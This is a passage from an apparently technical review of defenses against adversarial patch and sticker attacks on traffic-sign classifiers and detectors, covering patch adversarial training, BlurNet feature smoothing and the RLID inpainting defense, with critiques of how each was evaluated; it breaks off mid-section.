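There is no such breakdown by number of steps for signs. The 10.4% comes from the strong setting, but the error may keep rising beyond 1,000 steps, since the random-position model's error on CIFAR-10 was still rising steeply at that point. A few runs of 5,000 or 10,000 steps on the GTSRB models would show whether it does.

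### The protected centre

The patch may never touch the central 10×10 pixels, which leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions for an 8×8 square in a 32×32 image. Rao and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. A patch over the middle might hide the features that identify the image's class, so that the label would no longer be correct. They also found that without the rule, patches covering the centre significantly reduced accuracy, for instance in the model trained on random colours. The finding that training did not reduce clean accuracy therefore applies to training with the centre protected.

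For signs, this makes the test much easier. Eight of GTSRB's 43 classes are speed limits that differ only in their digits, which sit in the middle of the sign, as do the pictograms on warning signs. The attack can still reach the outer edges of a number, but it can't cover the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. Saxena and colleagues made a normal network misread at least half of the signs just by placing blank squares at the centre.

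Keeping patches off the middle of the sign is a defensible rule for an experiment. If a sticker completely hides the first digit of a speed limit, no classifier can recover it, and it would be unfair to count that as a failure of the training method. But a vandal has no reason to follow the rule, and many stickers would leave enough of the digit for a driver to read while adding strokes that mislead the network. A defense should handle these stickers, but the experiment excludes most of them. The robust accuracy of nearly 90% therefore applies only to attacks that avoid the middle of the sign.

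The difference would be easy to measure because Rao and colleagues released their code. Someone could attack the same models with patches at all 625 positions, then repeat the test with blank squares to separate out the effect of simply covering part of the image.

### Changing the signs as well as the network

If signs are vulnerable because small symbols tell them apart, one option is to make the symbols more distinct. Shua and colleagues combined this change, which goes beyond a model-level defense, with patch training, so their study also shows how well patch training works alone. Their baseline is DOA, not the moving-patch training of Rao and colleagues.

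They redesigned the signs in two stages. For each of their seven sign types, they collected five alternative pictograms from the internet, trained five models on each candidate, and kept the pictogram with the highest average robust accuracy. They then optimised the pictogram's colour by gradient descent while the network trained. Each round generates fresh images with the current colours, trains the network for a quarter of an epoch, attacks the images of one class, and nudges that class's colour in the direction that lowers the loss:

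$$c \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(c - 0.01 \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_c L)\big)$$

The search is PGD with the gradient's sign reversed, and the defender chooses the colours. It ran for 400 rounds. Shua and colleagues repeated it ten times and reported the model that did best on validation images.

The table compares the results under their four-sticker attack, with stickers covering about 5% of the image.

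| Network | Signs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| ResNet-18 | Redesigned | 97.11% | 83.86% |
| MobileNet | Original | 92.50% | 45.28% |
| MobileNet | Redesigned | 95.58% | 69.86% |

The redesign adds 16 points of robust accuracy for ResNet-18 and nearly 25 for MobileNet, and it also raises clean accuracy. Most of the gain seems real, even though DOA training varies so much that picking the best of ten runs could have inflated the figures. When Shua and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 from scratch on the finished designs, its robust accuracy was within 1.66 points of the original's.

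Colour contributed more to robustness than the choice of pictogram. A plausible reason is that a sticker can hide the distinctive part of a black silhouette, while any visible part of a coloured one still shows its colour. However, randomly assigning seven different strong colours, one to each sign, left the network less robust than using new pictograms in the standard colours.

People could still read the new signs. In an online study with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% for the standard signs and 93% for the version designed against stickers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants had seen a legend with all seven signs beforehand, so the study doesn't show how a driver at speed would interpret an unfamiliar red or blue bicycle.

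Shua and colleagues say that their method is not ready for use on roads, since they covered only seven of at least 43 sign types. A country would also have to replace its signs. However, a network trained with DOA on their synthetic images scored 93.38% on real GTSRB photographs of the same seven signs, compared with 79.49% for one trained normally. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that training on patches can help with ordinary variation between images.

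### Patch-trained sign detectors

A car has to find the sign before it can classify it. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, tested adversarially trained detectors on 14,651 signs in real street photographs. For each sign they worked out a perspective transform, so that the patch tilts with the sign, and a lighting adjustment:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

P holds the patch's colours, α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness. Both α and β are estimated by comparing the sign in the photograph with a clean digital picture of the same sign, so a patch on a sign in shadow comes out dark and low in contrast, as a printed sticker would.

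They trained three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, with and without patches. The training patches were specific to each image and placed at random positions. PGD took only five steps per patch but started from the previous epoch's patch. In the main test, the attacker designs one patch for each of 100 sign classes from five photographs and puts it on every sign of that class. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. "Adv." marks the adversarially trained versions.

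| Patch | Faster R-CNN | Adv. Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | Adv. YOLOF | DINO | Adv. DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.1% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 25×25 cm | 15.4% | 3.8% | 33.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| 25×51 cm | 22.4% | 6.1% | 42.7% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Two of 25×51 cm | 50.0% | 13.9% | 72.8% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 3.6% |

The smallest patch Hingun and colleagues test covers about 8% of the square around a stop sign of the size they assume, and it hardly affects the adversarially trained detectors. The training also doesn't seem to lower detection scores on clean images. They mention a loss of about 5 points in mean average precision, a standard detection score, but in their main results all three detectors score slightly or clearly higher after adversarial training. The 5-point figure may be left over from an earlier version of the benchmark.

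Oddly, the adversarially trained DINO misses 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of those with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to some patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, because the training patches were always on signs. If so, the 1.8% miss rate is weak evidence of robustness, and the model might mistake a sticker on a lamp post for a sign.

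The attacks may also have been too weak. A single patch for a whole class is easier to resist than one made for a particular photograph. On a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 classes, patches made for each sign raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% on YOLOF, and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. Hingun and colleagues ran this attack for 100 steps to save computing time. On CIFAR-10, the random-position model still looked safe after 100 steps, and most of its errors appeared later.

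Some of the robustness comes from the street conditions. When Hingun and colleagues placed the small patch on clean digital signs pasted into photographs, it succeeded 43.9% of the time against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.1% on real signs. Part of the gap is because the digital signs are unlike the training data, but the lighting adjustment also weakens patches considerably. The researchers call their conclusion tentative and ask for further research before anyone relies on it.

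### Adding faint noise to the patches

Moving-patch training takes a lot of computation in a detector, because a street scene can contain several signs and each needs its own patch. With n objects, k colour steps and t trial positions per step, the method of Rao and colleagues takes n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network for each training update. For five signs, 25 colour steps and four trial positions (one in each direction), that is 625 passes.

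*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to one. It places a square at a random position in an object's box, divides the square into 64 pieces, and keeps the 32 where the gradient of the loss is largest. The same gradient pass updates both the network's weights and the patch. Half of the objects carry no patch, much like the half-clean batches. The random placement also keeps the detector from using the patch as a clue to where the box should go, a risk consistent with DINO's odd results.

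The method also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 4 units out of 255, and this turned out to be essential. Li and colleagues tested person detectors against a printed patch and two kinds of adversarial clothing. The scores are average precision, where higher is better.

| Training | Patch | Clothing, AdvTexture | Clothing, AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
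| Whole-image noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone did not help Li and colleagues' detector, even against a patch. This is hard to reconcile with the results on sign classifiers, where training on patches worked and training on whole-image noise mostly failed. The tasks differ in many ways, and they started from a network that had already gone through whole-image adversarial training, which they consider necessary for detectors. Doubling the width of the training square cut the score against the printed patch from 78.3% to 63.4%, perhaps because the larger square hid too much of the object.

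The paper reports no results on traffic signs. Its detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose 80 categories include stop signs, but the paper gives scores only for people and for the average over all categories. On that average, the full method scored 37.8% under a strong patch attack, compared with 30.7% for training on whole-image noise and 18.4% for normal training. The REAP photographs and code are public, so the combined training could be tested on real signs without new data.

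## Smoothing the first layer's features: BlurNet

BlurNet, which Raju and Lipasti circulated in 2019 and published in 2020, smooths the output of the network's first layer, where stickers cause sharp local jumps. It needs no attacked images, whereas training on patches takes a PGD run for each one.

### Spikes in the feature maps

Raju and Lipasti compared LISA-CNN's first-layer feature maps for plain stop signs and for signs with RP2 stickers. Neighbouring values in a feature map are normally similar, but the values spiked where the stickers were. The spikes were large enough to change the label after passing through the later layers.

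A blur replaces each value with an average of its neighbourhood. If one cell holds 10 and the 24 cells around it hold 1, a 5×5 average reduces the 10 to 1.36. BlurNet blurs each feature map separately, so the responses of different filters don't mix.

Raju and Lipasti also computed Fourier spectra, which describe a grid of values as a sum of waves. Gradual changes appear as low frequencies and abrupt ones as high frequencies. The image's spectrum looked similar with and without stickers, presumably because a stop sign's letters and border already have sharp edges. In the first layer's maps, the stickers added mostly high frequencies, and a 5×5 blur removed most of them. The blur left some low-frequency changes, which Raju and Lipasti considered much less influential.

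BlurNet blurs only the first layer's feature maps because the second layer's maps contain strong high frequencies even for an ordinary stop sign, and filters in higher layers lowered accuracy.

### Blurring the image or the features

Raju and Lipasti compared the two places to apply a blur by computing stickers against the undefended network and testing them on the same network with a blur added. The table gives results on the 40 stop signs.

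| Blur | Accuracy on clean stop signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3×3 on the image | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5×5 on the image | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3×3 on the features | 100% | 65% |
| 5×5 on the features | 87.5% | 17.5% |

The 5×5 feature blur cuts the number of changed predictions from 36 to 7, but the network now misreads five clean stop signs. Since the success rate counts only changed predictions, robust accuracy could be as low as 70%.

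Raju and Lipasti conclude that blurring features is better than blurring images. The reason isn't obvious, because a blur and a convolutional filter are both weighted sums over a sliding window. If both move one pixel at a time, their order makes no difference except at the image's edges. Two other things can make the order matter.

One is that convolutional layers usually set negative responses to zero. Suppose two neighbouring responses are +10 and −10. Blurring before this step averages them to 0, while blurring afterwards gives 5 because the −10 has already become 0. Blurring the image should therefore flatten a spike at least as much as blurring the features, but the table suggests the opposite.

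The other possible explanation is the filters' step size. If the first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, neighbouring cells in a feature map correspond to places two pixels apart in the image, and a 5×5 feature blur spans about nine pixels. It would then be much stronger than a 5×5 image blur. Only the 5×5 feature blur caused errors on clean signs, which fits this explanation. A 9×9 image blur would have been a useful comparison, but Raju and Lipasti give results only for 3×3 and 5×5.

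The experiment also provides little evidence about an attacker who knows about the blur. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that testing a defense against attacks that ignore it is necessary but of very limited use. Raju and Lipasti went on to test white-box and adaptive attacks on networks that learn to smooth their own features.

### Penalties for rough feature maps

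A fixed blur also made the network less confident in its predictions. Raju and Lipasti therefore tried adding a penalty to the training loss, so that the network could learn to smooth while learning to classify.

In one version, the network keeps a separate blur layer but learns its weights. Training penalizes the largest weight in each blur filter. If a 5×5 filter's weights add up to 1, this penalty is lowest when all 25 weights equal 0.04, which makes the filter a plain average.

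The other versions have no blur layer. The first uses total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring cells in a feature map F:

$$TV(F) = \sum_{i,j} |F_{i+1,j} - F_{i,j}| + |F_{i,j+1} - F_{i,j}|$$

Training then minimises the usual loss plus the average total variation of the first layer's K feature maps, multiplied by a strength α:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x;w), y\big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} TV(F_k(x))\Big]$$

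Here are two small grids, one with a gradual slope and the other with a spike in the middle:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\1&2&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\1&10&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first grid, each row has two differences of 1 and the columns have none, so the total variation is 6. In the second, the middle row contributes 9 + 7, the middle column 8 + 8, and the other two rows 2 each, for a total of 36. Raising the entire middle column to 10 gives 48, or 16 per raised cell, compared with 36 for the single spike. A broad, even change therefore increases total variation less per cell than an isolated one, which an attacker might exploit.

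The penalty encourages smoother maps but doesn't guarantee them, because the network can also reduce the penalty without smoothing anything. If it divides all its first-layer outputs by ten and multiplies the next layer's weights by ten, the predictions stay the same and the total variation falls by 90%.

The remaining two versions use Tikhonov regularization, a general method that penalises the squared or plain length of some transformed quantity. The high-frequency version subtracts a moving average from each feature map and penalises the length of the remainder, which is small for a smooth map and large for one with a spike. The pseudoinverse version starts from a matrix that takes differences between neighbours, computes its approximate inverse, and multiplies the feature maps by that inverse, entry by entry. Raju and Lipasti describe the inverse as a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual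 changes and removes abrupt ones. Penalising the length of a low-pass filter's output is strange, because that length measures the smooth content the defense is supposed to preserve.

### White-box results

In the white-box test, Raju and Lipasti ran the RP2 attack for 300 iterations with each of the 17 wrong labels as the target. The table gives the average success rate over these labels and the rate for the worst-case target, the label with the highest success rate. Accuracy is measured on the full test set with all 18 classes.

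| Model | Test accuracy | Average success | Success, worst-case target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91% | 49.18% | 90% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.3 | 85.6% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Whole-image adversarial training | 77.9% | 11.94% | 20% |
| Learned 3×3 filter | 86.3% | 30% | 55% |
| Learned 5×5 filter | 86.3% | 24.11% | 47.5% |
| Learned 7×7 filter | 87% | 11.61% | 30% |
| Total variation, α = 0.0001 | 85.6% | 7.92% | 17.5% |
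| Total variation, α = 0.00001 | 82.3% | 8.47% | 30% |
| Tikhonov, high-frequency | 84.5% | 5.42% | 10% |
| Tikhonov, pseudoinverse | 83.6% | 13.9% | 35% |

The high-frequency Tikhonov model looks best, with the attack changing its prediction for four of 40 signs under its worst-case target. The stronger total-variation model has seven changed predictions. It misclassifies 14.4% of clean test images, compared with 9% for the undefended network, so it would make about 60% more errors on signs without stickers.

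Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. The weaker total-variation penalty should interfere less with ordinary training, yet the model trained with it has a test accuracy three points lower than the model trained with the stronger penalty. The results for randomized smoothing are even less regular, with a worst-case attack success rate of 67.5% at σ = 0.1, 70% at σ = 0.2 and 22.5% at σ = 0.3.

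The attack also seems weaker than the one Wu and colleagues used on the same kind of network. In their test, whole-image adversarial training left more than half of the stop signs misclassified, while here it limits the attacker to a 20% success rate. The networks and training settings differ, and Wu and colleagues let the attack produce any wrong label, while Raju and Lipasti aimed for one label at a time.

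An average success rate of 7.92% over 40 signs and 17 labels is about 54 successful combinations of sign and label. No single label worked on more than seven signs (17.5%), but different labels may have worked on different signs. The published percentages are consistent with an attacker changing anywhere from 7 to 40 signs by trying all 17 labels on each.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing defenses usually count any error as a success for the attacker, because a model that resists such attacks also resists targeted ones. This standard also suits stop signs, where any wrong label can be dangerous.

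### The low-frequency attack

Raju and Lipasti next designed an adaptive attack for each defense. For the learned filters, they reasoned that an attacker should use low frequencies because a blur removes high ones.

They took the method from Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a grid as a sum of cosine waves with one number for the strength of each. The attack sets the strengths of the fast waves to zero and converts the rest back into pixels:

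$$\delta_{\text{low}} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M * \mathrm{DCT}(m * \delta)\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, m is the sticker mask from before, and M is a second mask that keeps only the n×n lowest-frequency waves. The default n was 16, which keeps 256 of the 1,024 waves for each colour in a 32×32 image. The attacker optimises δ through the whole formula, and so searches for low-frequency patterns from the start.

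For the total-variation and Tikhonov models, the adaptive attack adds the model's smoothness penalty to the attacker's loss. The attacker then looks for stickers that make the model predict the attacker's chosen label while keeping the first layer's feature maps smooth.

The next table compares the plain white-box attack with the adaptive one. The size of the change is its length divided by the length of the original image.

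| Model | Plain attack, worst-case target | Adaptive attack, worst-case target | Size of change, plain | Size of change, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned 3×3 filter | 55% | 52.5% | 0.201 | 0.546 |
| Learned 5×5 filter | 47.5% | 75% | 0.189 | 0.539 |
| Learned 7×7 filter | 30% | 20% | 0.203 | 0.539 |
| Total variation, α = 0.0001 | 17.5% | 20% | 0.224 | 0.044 |
| Total variation, α = 0.00001 | 30% | 25% | 0.199 | 0.046 |
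| Tikhonov, high-frequency | 10% | 47.5% | 0.214 | 0.147 |
| Tikhonov, pseudoinverse | 35% | 45% | 0.222 | 0.141 |

The high-frequency Tikhonov model drops from first place to well behind total variation. For its worst-case target, the adaptive attack changes the model's predictions for 19 signs instead of 4. Raju and Lipasti report a robustness loss of nearly 30%, but their tables show 37.5 percentage points. They suggest that the penalty's moving average may have covered too small a window, and that a larger one would filter more aggressively but possibly reduce accuracy.

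The 5×5 filter also does much worse, with 30 signs changed instead of 19. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the defense, because cosine waves extend across the whole image. Removing some of them spreads the change beyond the stickers' edges, and the formula does not trim it back. The adaptive changes are almost three times as large as the plain ones. Raju and Lipasti say that their adaptive attacks go beyond what a person with stickers could do. Some of the 75% may come from this extra freedom.

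### Why 20% is not a ceiling

Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks as a way to find an upper bound on *robustness*, so the 20% adaptive attack success rate against the total variation model is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. Raju and Lipasti mistakenly present their adaptive results as upper bounds on the attack success rate, and they call total variation the truly robust model because its rate is so low.

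The Tikhonov result shows how far off such a figure can be. The plain attack found only four successful stickers. It could in principle have found all 19 that the attack with the added penalty found, because both attacks had the same stickers to choose from and the network's weights, and therefore its predictions, were the same. The experiment doesn't rule out a similar failure against total variation.

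For the 7×7 filter, the adaptive attack did worse than the plain one. Raju and Lipasti then reduced n to 8, which keeps only 64 waves per colour, and the success rate for the worst-case target rose to 35%, compared with 20% for the default attack. They take this as evidence that the filter holds up even against an adaptive attacker, but the increase came from changing a single setting. Each model should be judged by the highest attack success rate against it, which is 35% for the 7×7 filter and 30% for the weaker total-variation model.

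Carlini and colleagues recommend this check. An adaptive attack should do better than any other, and researchers should compare attacks on each image separately. If the adaptive attack does worse, its design needs more work.

The low-frequency attack may be a poor choice for small images. Sharma and colleagues developed it on images 299 pixels wide, where it helped against adversarially trained networks, especially when the attacker had few iterations. Once an unrestricted attack had enough iterations to succeed consistently, restricting its frequencies made it less effective. The restriction did not help on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the narrower range of frequencies in such small images. Sign crops of that size probably have the same problem.

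The attack on total variation has a more basic problem. It includes the smoothness penalty, which the network was trained with but doesn't compute when it classifies an image. A sticker succeeds if the label changes, however rough the feature maps are. The plain attack already goes through every part of the defended network, so adding the penalty only gives the attacker a second goal that may conflict with the first. The attack with the penalty changed the image only a fifth as much as the plain one, so the penalty probably restrained the attacker.

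Raju and Lipasti say they followed the guidelines of Tramèr and colleagues, who advise attacking the full defense directly and adding extra loss terms only when necessary. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 published defenses they studied, although nearly all of them came with some adaptive evaluation. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

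A simpler attack on BlurNet would run PGD on the sticker colours to raise the loss on "stop", with no penalty for roughness or for the size of the change. It should use many random starts, run for more than 300 iterations, and be able to move the stickers. Raju and Lipasti used the published RP2 mask, whose fixed positions Shua and colleagues found too weak on their own signs.

Even on the published numbers, the advantage over whole-image adversarial training is doubtful. Raju and Lipasti tested the adversarially trained network with the total-variation attack, which succeeded on 11 signs (27.5%) for the worst-case target, compared with 8 (20%) for the total-variation model. That difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all targets, the success rate was lower for the adversarially trained network, at 5.85% compared with 8.33%. The total-variation model has a clearer advantage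 in test accuracy, where it leads by almost eight percentage points.

### Faint changes to the whole image

BlurNet gives no protection against the older kind of attack, which changes pixels across the whole image. Raju and Lipasti tested it with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 units out of 255. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in 10 steps against the undefended network and all seven smoothed models. They had expected this, because BlurNet is designed for changes confined to one part of the sign.

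Some defenses appear robust because they make gradients useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. BlurNet probably doesn't do this, at least for faint changes, because an attack with only ten gradient steps worked on every image. A better sticker attack on BlurNet could therefore probably use ordinary gradients.

### Later work on smoothing and clipping

The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) cites BlurNet, but no one appears to have published an independent test of it against a stronger sticker attack. Later researchers have mostly studied related ideas against other attacks.

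*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) added blurring inside networks to reduce aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a grid too coarsely. This made classifiers somewhat more robust to whole-image attacks without adversarial training. In *First line of defense* (2024), a redesigned first layer produced feature maps that looked nearly the same for clean and attacked images, while an ordinary network's maps became much noisier under attack. This resembles the observation behind BlurNet and is limited as evidence in the same way, because the maps show the effect of only one attack.

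Smoothing alone can also make a network choose the wrong label. *Blurring Fools the Network* (2020) describes attacks that do this by blurring either the image or the strongest peaks in its features. Those peaks often carry information about the object, which may be why BlurNet's fixed 5×5 feature blur caused errors on clean stop signs.

Feature Norm Clip, a 2021 defense, limits only large feature values. According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), it is based on the observation that the vector of feature values at a position is usually longer where there is a patch. The defense sets a maximum length and scales down any vector that exceeds it. It can therefore affect a large uniform patch, which a blur would leave mostly intact away from its edges. Adversarial Patch-feature Energy, from 2022, combines feature filtering with a search for the region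 that contains the patch.

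## Finding the patch and removing it

BlurNet smooths every part of a sign in the same way. Another group of defenses first estimates where the patch is, then blanks or repaints that region and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In the notation used for patches, the cleaned image is

$$\hat{x} = (1 - \hat{m}) * \tilde{x} + \hat{m} * r$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image from the camera, $\hat{m}$ is the estimated mask, and r is the fill, which can be plain black or a guess at what the patch hides. If the mask covers the whole patch and the guess is good, the classifier receives something close to the clean sign. If the mask misses the patch, the attack succeeds. The mask can also cover a genuine part of the sign, such as the 3 in a speed limit of 30, and the defense then damages the image even when nobody has attacked the sign.

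The scheme is convenient because the classifier needs no retraining. However, everything depends on telling a patch from a sign.

### Two early methods

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, discussed a defense that looks for the patch in the classifier's gradients. The defense, which later papers call digital watermarking, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, as PGD does. This gives a saliency map, with large values where a small change of colour would change the loss a lot. A patch that controls the label tends to produce a dense cluster of large values, and the defense masks out such clusters.

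Local gradient smoothing, from *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), ignores the classifier and examines only the picture. Adversarial patches usually look like coloured noise, so neighbouring pixels inside them differ sharply. The defense measures these jumps and multiplies each pixel by a factor that is small where the jumps are large:

$$\hat{x} = x * (1 - \lambda \, g(x))$$

The function g gives the size of the jump at each pixel, scaled between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a pixel of brightness 0.8 at a jump of 0.9 drops to 0.08, while the same pixel in a flat area stays at 0.8. The formula darkens busy areas more than it blurs them, despite its name. A threshold leaves areas with only mild variation unchanged.

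Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, first repeated the original tests with an iterative gradient attack closely related to PGD, and found mostly the same robustness as published. They then changed the attack to account for the preprocessing. They did not test road signs. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

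| Patch | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack includes it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The smallest patch covers about 2% of the image. The attacker could place patches only in the corners, so the collapse did not depend on clever placement. The two defenses ran on different classifiers, Inception-V3 for smoothing and VGG19 for watermarking, so the table does not show which defense is better.

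The two defenses needed different attacks. For smoothing, Chiang and colleagues computed gradients through the formula above. The threshold has no useful gradient because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its result, but the gradient through the multiplication was enough for the attack to succeed.

Digital watermarking is harder to differentiate, so the attack on it used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a 2018 technique. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass to get the label. On the backward pass, which computes gradients, it replaces the defense with a simple stand-in, in this case the identity function, which treats the defense as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradients are wrong in detail but still point in a useful direction.

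*Local Gradients Smoothing* reports that its smoothing method was by far the most resistant to BPDA of the defenses it compared. That may well be true, but BPDA uses approximate gradients, and Chiang and colleagues did not need to approximate because most of the method's formula has an ordinary gradient. Resistance to an attack with approximate gradients is a poor guide to resistance to an attack with better ones.

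Hayes's paper had already discussed attacks that get around such defenses, and Rao and colleagues later remarked that the paper had cast doubt on its own approach. *PatchCleanser* says the failure of these two methods inspired the search for defenses with proofs.

### Repainting German signs

Blanking a region also removes whatever part of the sign was there. Chen and Wei (2023) therefore trained one network to find the patch and a second to repaint the sign underneath. They present this method, Region Localizing and Inpainting Defense (RLID), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*.

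The localizing network begins with an encoder, a stack of convolutional layers that turns the image into feature maps. Two decoders turn these maps into grids the size of the image. One predicts the patch's outline, where its colours contrast with the sign around it. The other predicts the region inside the outline, using the observation that deep layers respond unusually strongly to a patch, which is also the basis of Feature Norm Clip.

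A patch covers only a few percent of the image, so a network that marked nothing would be right about nearly every pixel. Chen and Wei found that an ordinary loss did tend to give masks that were all black or all white. They fixed this by weighting the two kinds of error differently. For a pixel with true value t (1 inside the patch, 0 outside) and prediction p, the loss is

$$\ell(p, t) = \max(0,\, p - t) + \alpha \max(0,\, t - p)$$

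With α = 10, for example, missing a patch pixel costs ten times as much as wrongly marking a clean one.

The inpainting network starts by adjusting the features in the marked region to match those in a narrow ring around it:

$$v' = \frac{v - \mu_{\text{patch}}}{\sigma_{\text{patch}}} \, \sigma_{\text{ring}} + \mu_{\text{ring}}$$

The μ's are means and the σ's are standard deviations. If the features in the marked region have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and those in the ring have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 18 in the marked region becomes 4. Later layers then add detail. Using statistics from the ring instead of the whole image matters because a crop also includes background, such as trees, that doesn't help in repainting a sign's red border.

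Training compares the inpainter's output with the clean original both pixel by pixel and through the feature maps of a standard VGG19 network. The feature-map comparison gives more weight to deep layers because an adversarial pattern's effect grows with depth. Another network learns to distinguish repaired signs from real ones, which pushes the inpainter towards realistic results.

Chen and Wei first tried adjusting one shared encoder for both tasks at once. This worked poorly, probably because finding a patch requires yes-or-no values while repainting requires detail. They settled on training in four stages. They first trained a temporary encoder and the localizer, then used the resulting masks to guide the training of the main encoder and the inpainter. Finally, they froze the main encoder and trained the localizer again, and then the inpainter.

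### Accuracy by attack and classifier

To produce training data, Chen and Wei attacked ordinary GTSRB classifiers and paired each attacked sign with its clean original. They used the 2,500 largest training images and 800 test images covering all 43 classes. Every image was at least 90×90 pixels before they scaled it to 256×256. The test therefore leaves out distant signs, which would give a localizer far fewer pixels.

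The table shows the percentage of signs classified correctly under three attacks, with patches covering 5% of the image. Meaningful Stickers puts a realistic everyday sticker on the sign and searches only for the best position. The other two, Brown et al.'s patch and the similar LaVAN attack, put the patch in a random position and optimise its colours. Each optimised patch had to work on all images.

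| Classifier | Attack | No defense | Digital watermarking | Local gradient smoothing | Feature Norm Clip | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 97.37 | 90.75 | 95.75 | 91.87 | 95.50 |
| ResNet-50 | Stickers | 29.50 | 53.13 | 52.25 | 57.13 | 83.88 |
| ResNet-50 | Brown patch | 45.12 | 80.25 | 83.63 | 84.62 | 92.88 |
| ResNet-50 | LaVAN | 50.75 | 80.13 | 85.25 | 84.87 | 92.88 |
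| Inception-V3 | None | 90.62 | 89.12 | 90.62 | 88.00 | 90.62 |
| Inception-V3 | Stickers | 49.57 | 54.83 | 56.72 | 46.25 | 79.88 |
| Inception-V3 | Brown patch | 11.87 | 32.13 | 69.63 | 80.00 | 90.50 |
| Inception-V3 | LaVAN | 2.13 | 11.11 | 63.62 | 79.87 | 88.62 |
| VGG19 | None | 97.00 | 81.87 | 96.00 | 77.50 | 96.38 |
| VGG19 | Stickers | 35.87 | 36.55 | 36.97 | 42.01 | 78.25 |
| VGG19 | Brown patch | 19.42 | 33.96 | 64.22 | 65.16 | 89.50 |
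| VGG19 | LaVAN | 22.80 | 36.09 | 68.29 | 64.78 | 87.88 |

RLID scores highest in every row for attacked signs, averaging 87%, compared with 67% for Feature Norm Clip, 65% for smoothing and 46% for watermarking. With RLID, the classifier gets 15 fewer of 800 clean signs right with ResNet-50, 5 fewer with VGG19 and no fewer with Inception-V3.

The comparison favours RLID because Chen and Wei trained it on the same three attacks they used for testing, while the other defenses ran with the default settings from their original papers. A fairer comparison would also tune the other defenses' thresholds on attacked signs.

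Realistic stickers were the hardest case for RLID on all three classifiers, even though its training included them. They lowered accuracy by about nine to eleven points more than the noisier patches did, which is consistent with the idea that RLID depends on a patch looking out of place.

Chen and Wei also computed patches separately for each image, on ResNet-50 only. With patches at 5% of the area, the Brown attack cut the undefended network's accuracy to 2.38%, and RLID restored it to 91.25%. For LaVAN, the figures were 2.63% and 89.13%. In these tests, RLID is effective against both attacks as long as the attacker doesn't know it is there.

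### The outline does most of the work

Chen and Wei removed parts of RLID one at a time and measured accuracy on ResNet-50 under the Brown patch.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RLID | 92.88% |
| Outline only, no region prediction | 91.75% |
| Repainting with statistics from the whole image | 87.38% |
| Black filling instead of repainting | 73.88% |

Repainting the patch area scored 19 percentage points higher than filling it with black, which scored 73.88%. A classifier trained on ordinary signs wasn't trained on signs with blacked-out areas, and those areas may cover useful parts of the sign. However, local gradient smoothing scored 83.63% on the same attack without repainting, so a crude method can do better than black filling.

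The region decoder, which is meant to detect the patch's effect inside the network, adds only about one percentage point, or nine signs out of 800. The defense locates the patch almost entirely by its visible outline, which an attacker can change without giving up the attack.

Chen and Wei found that a version of RLID trained on one noisy square patch worked well against another, since the shapes were alike. The defense became much less effective when a patch's shape was far from those in training or its edges were smoother. They give no figures for this drop, though it is probably the most important result in the paper.

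### An adaptive test that was too weak

Chen and Wei attacked the whole system. They used BPDA with the two optimised patches, at 5% of the area, against ResNet-50 with each defense in place.

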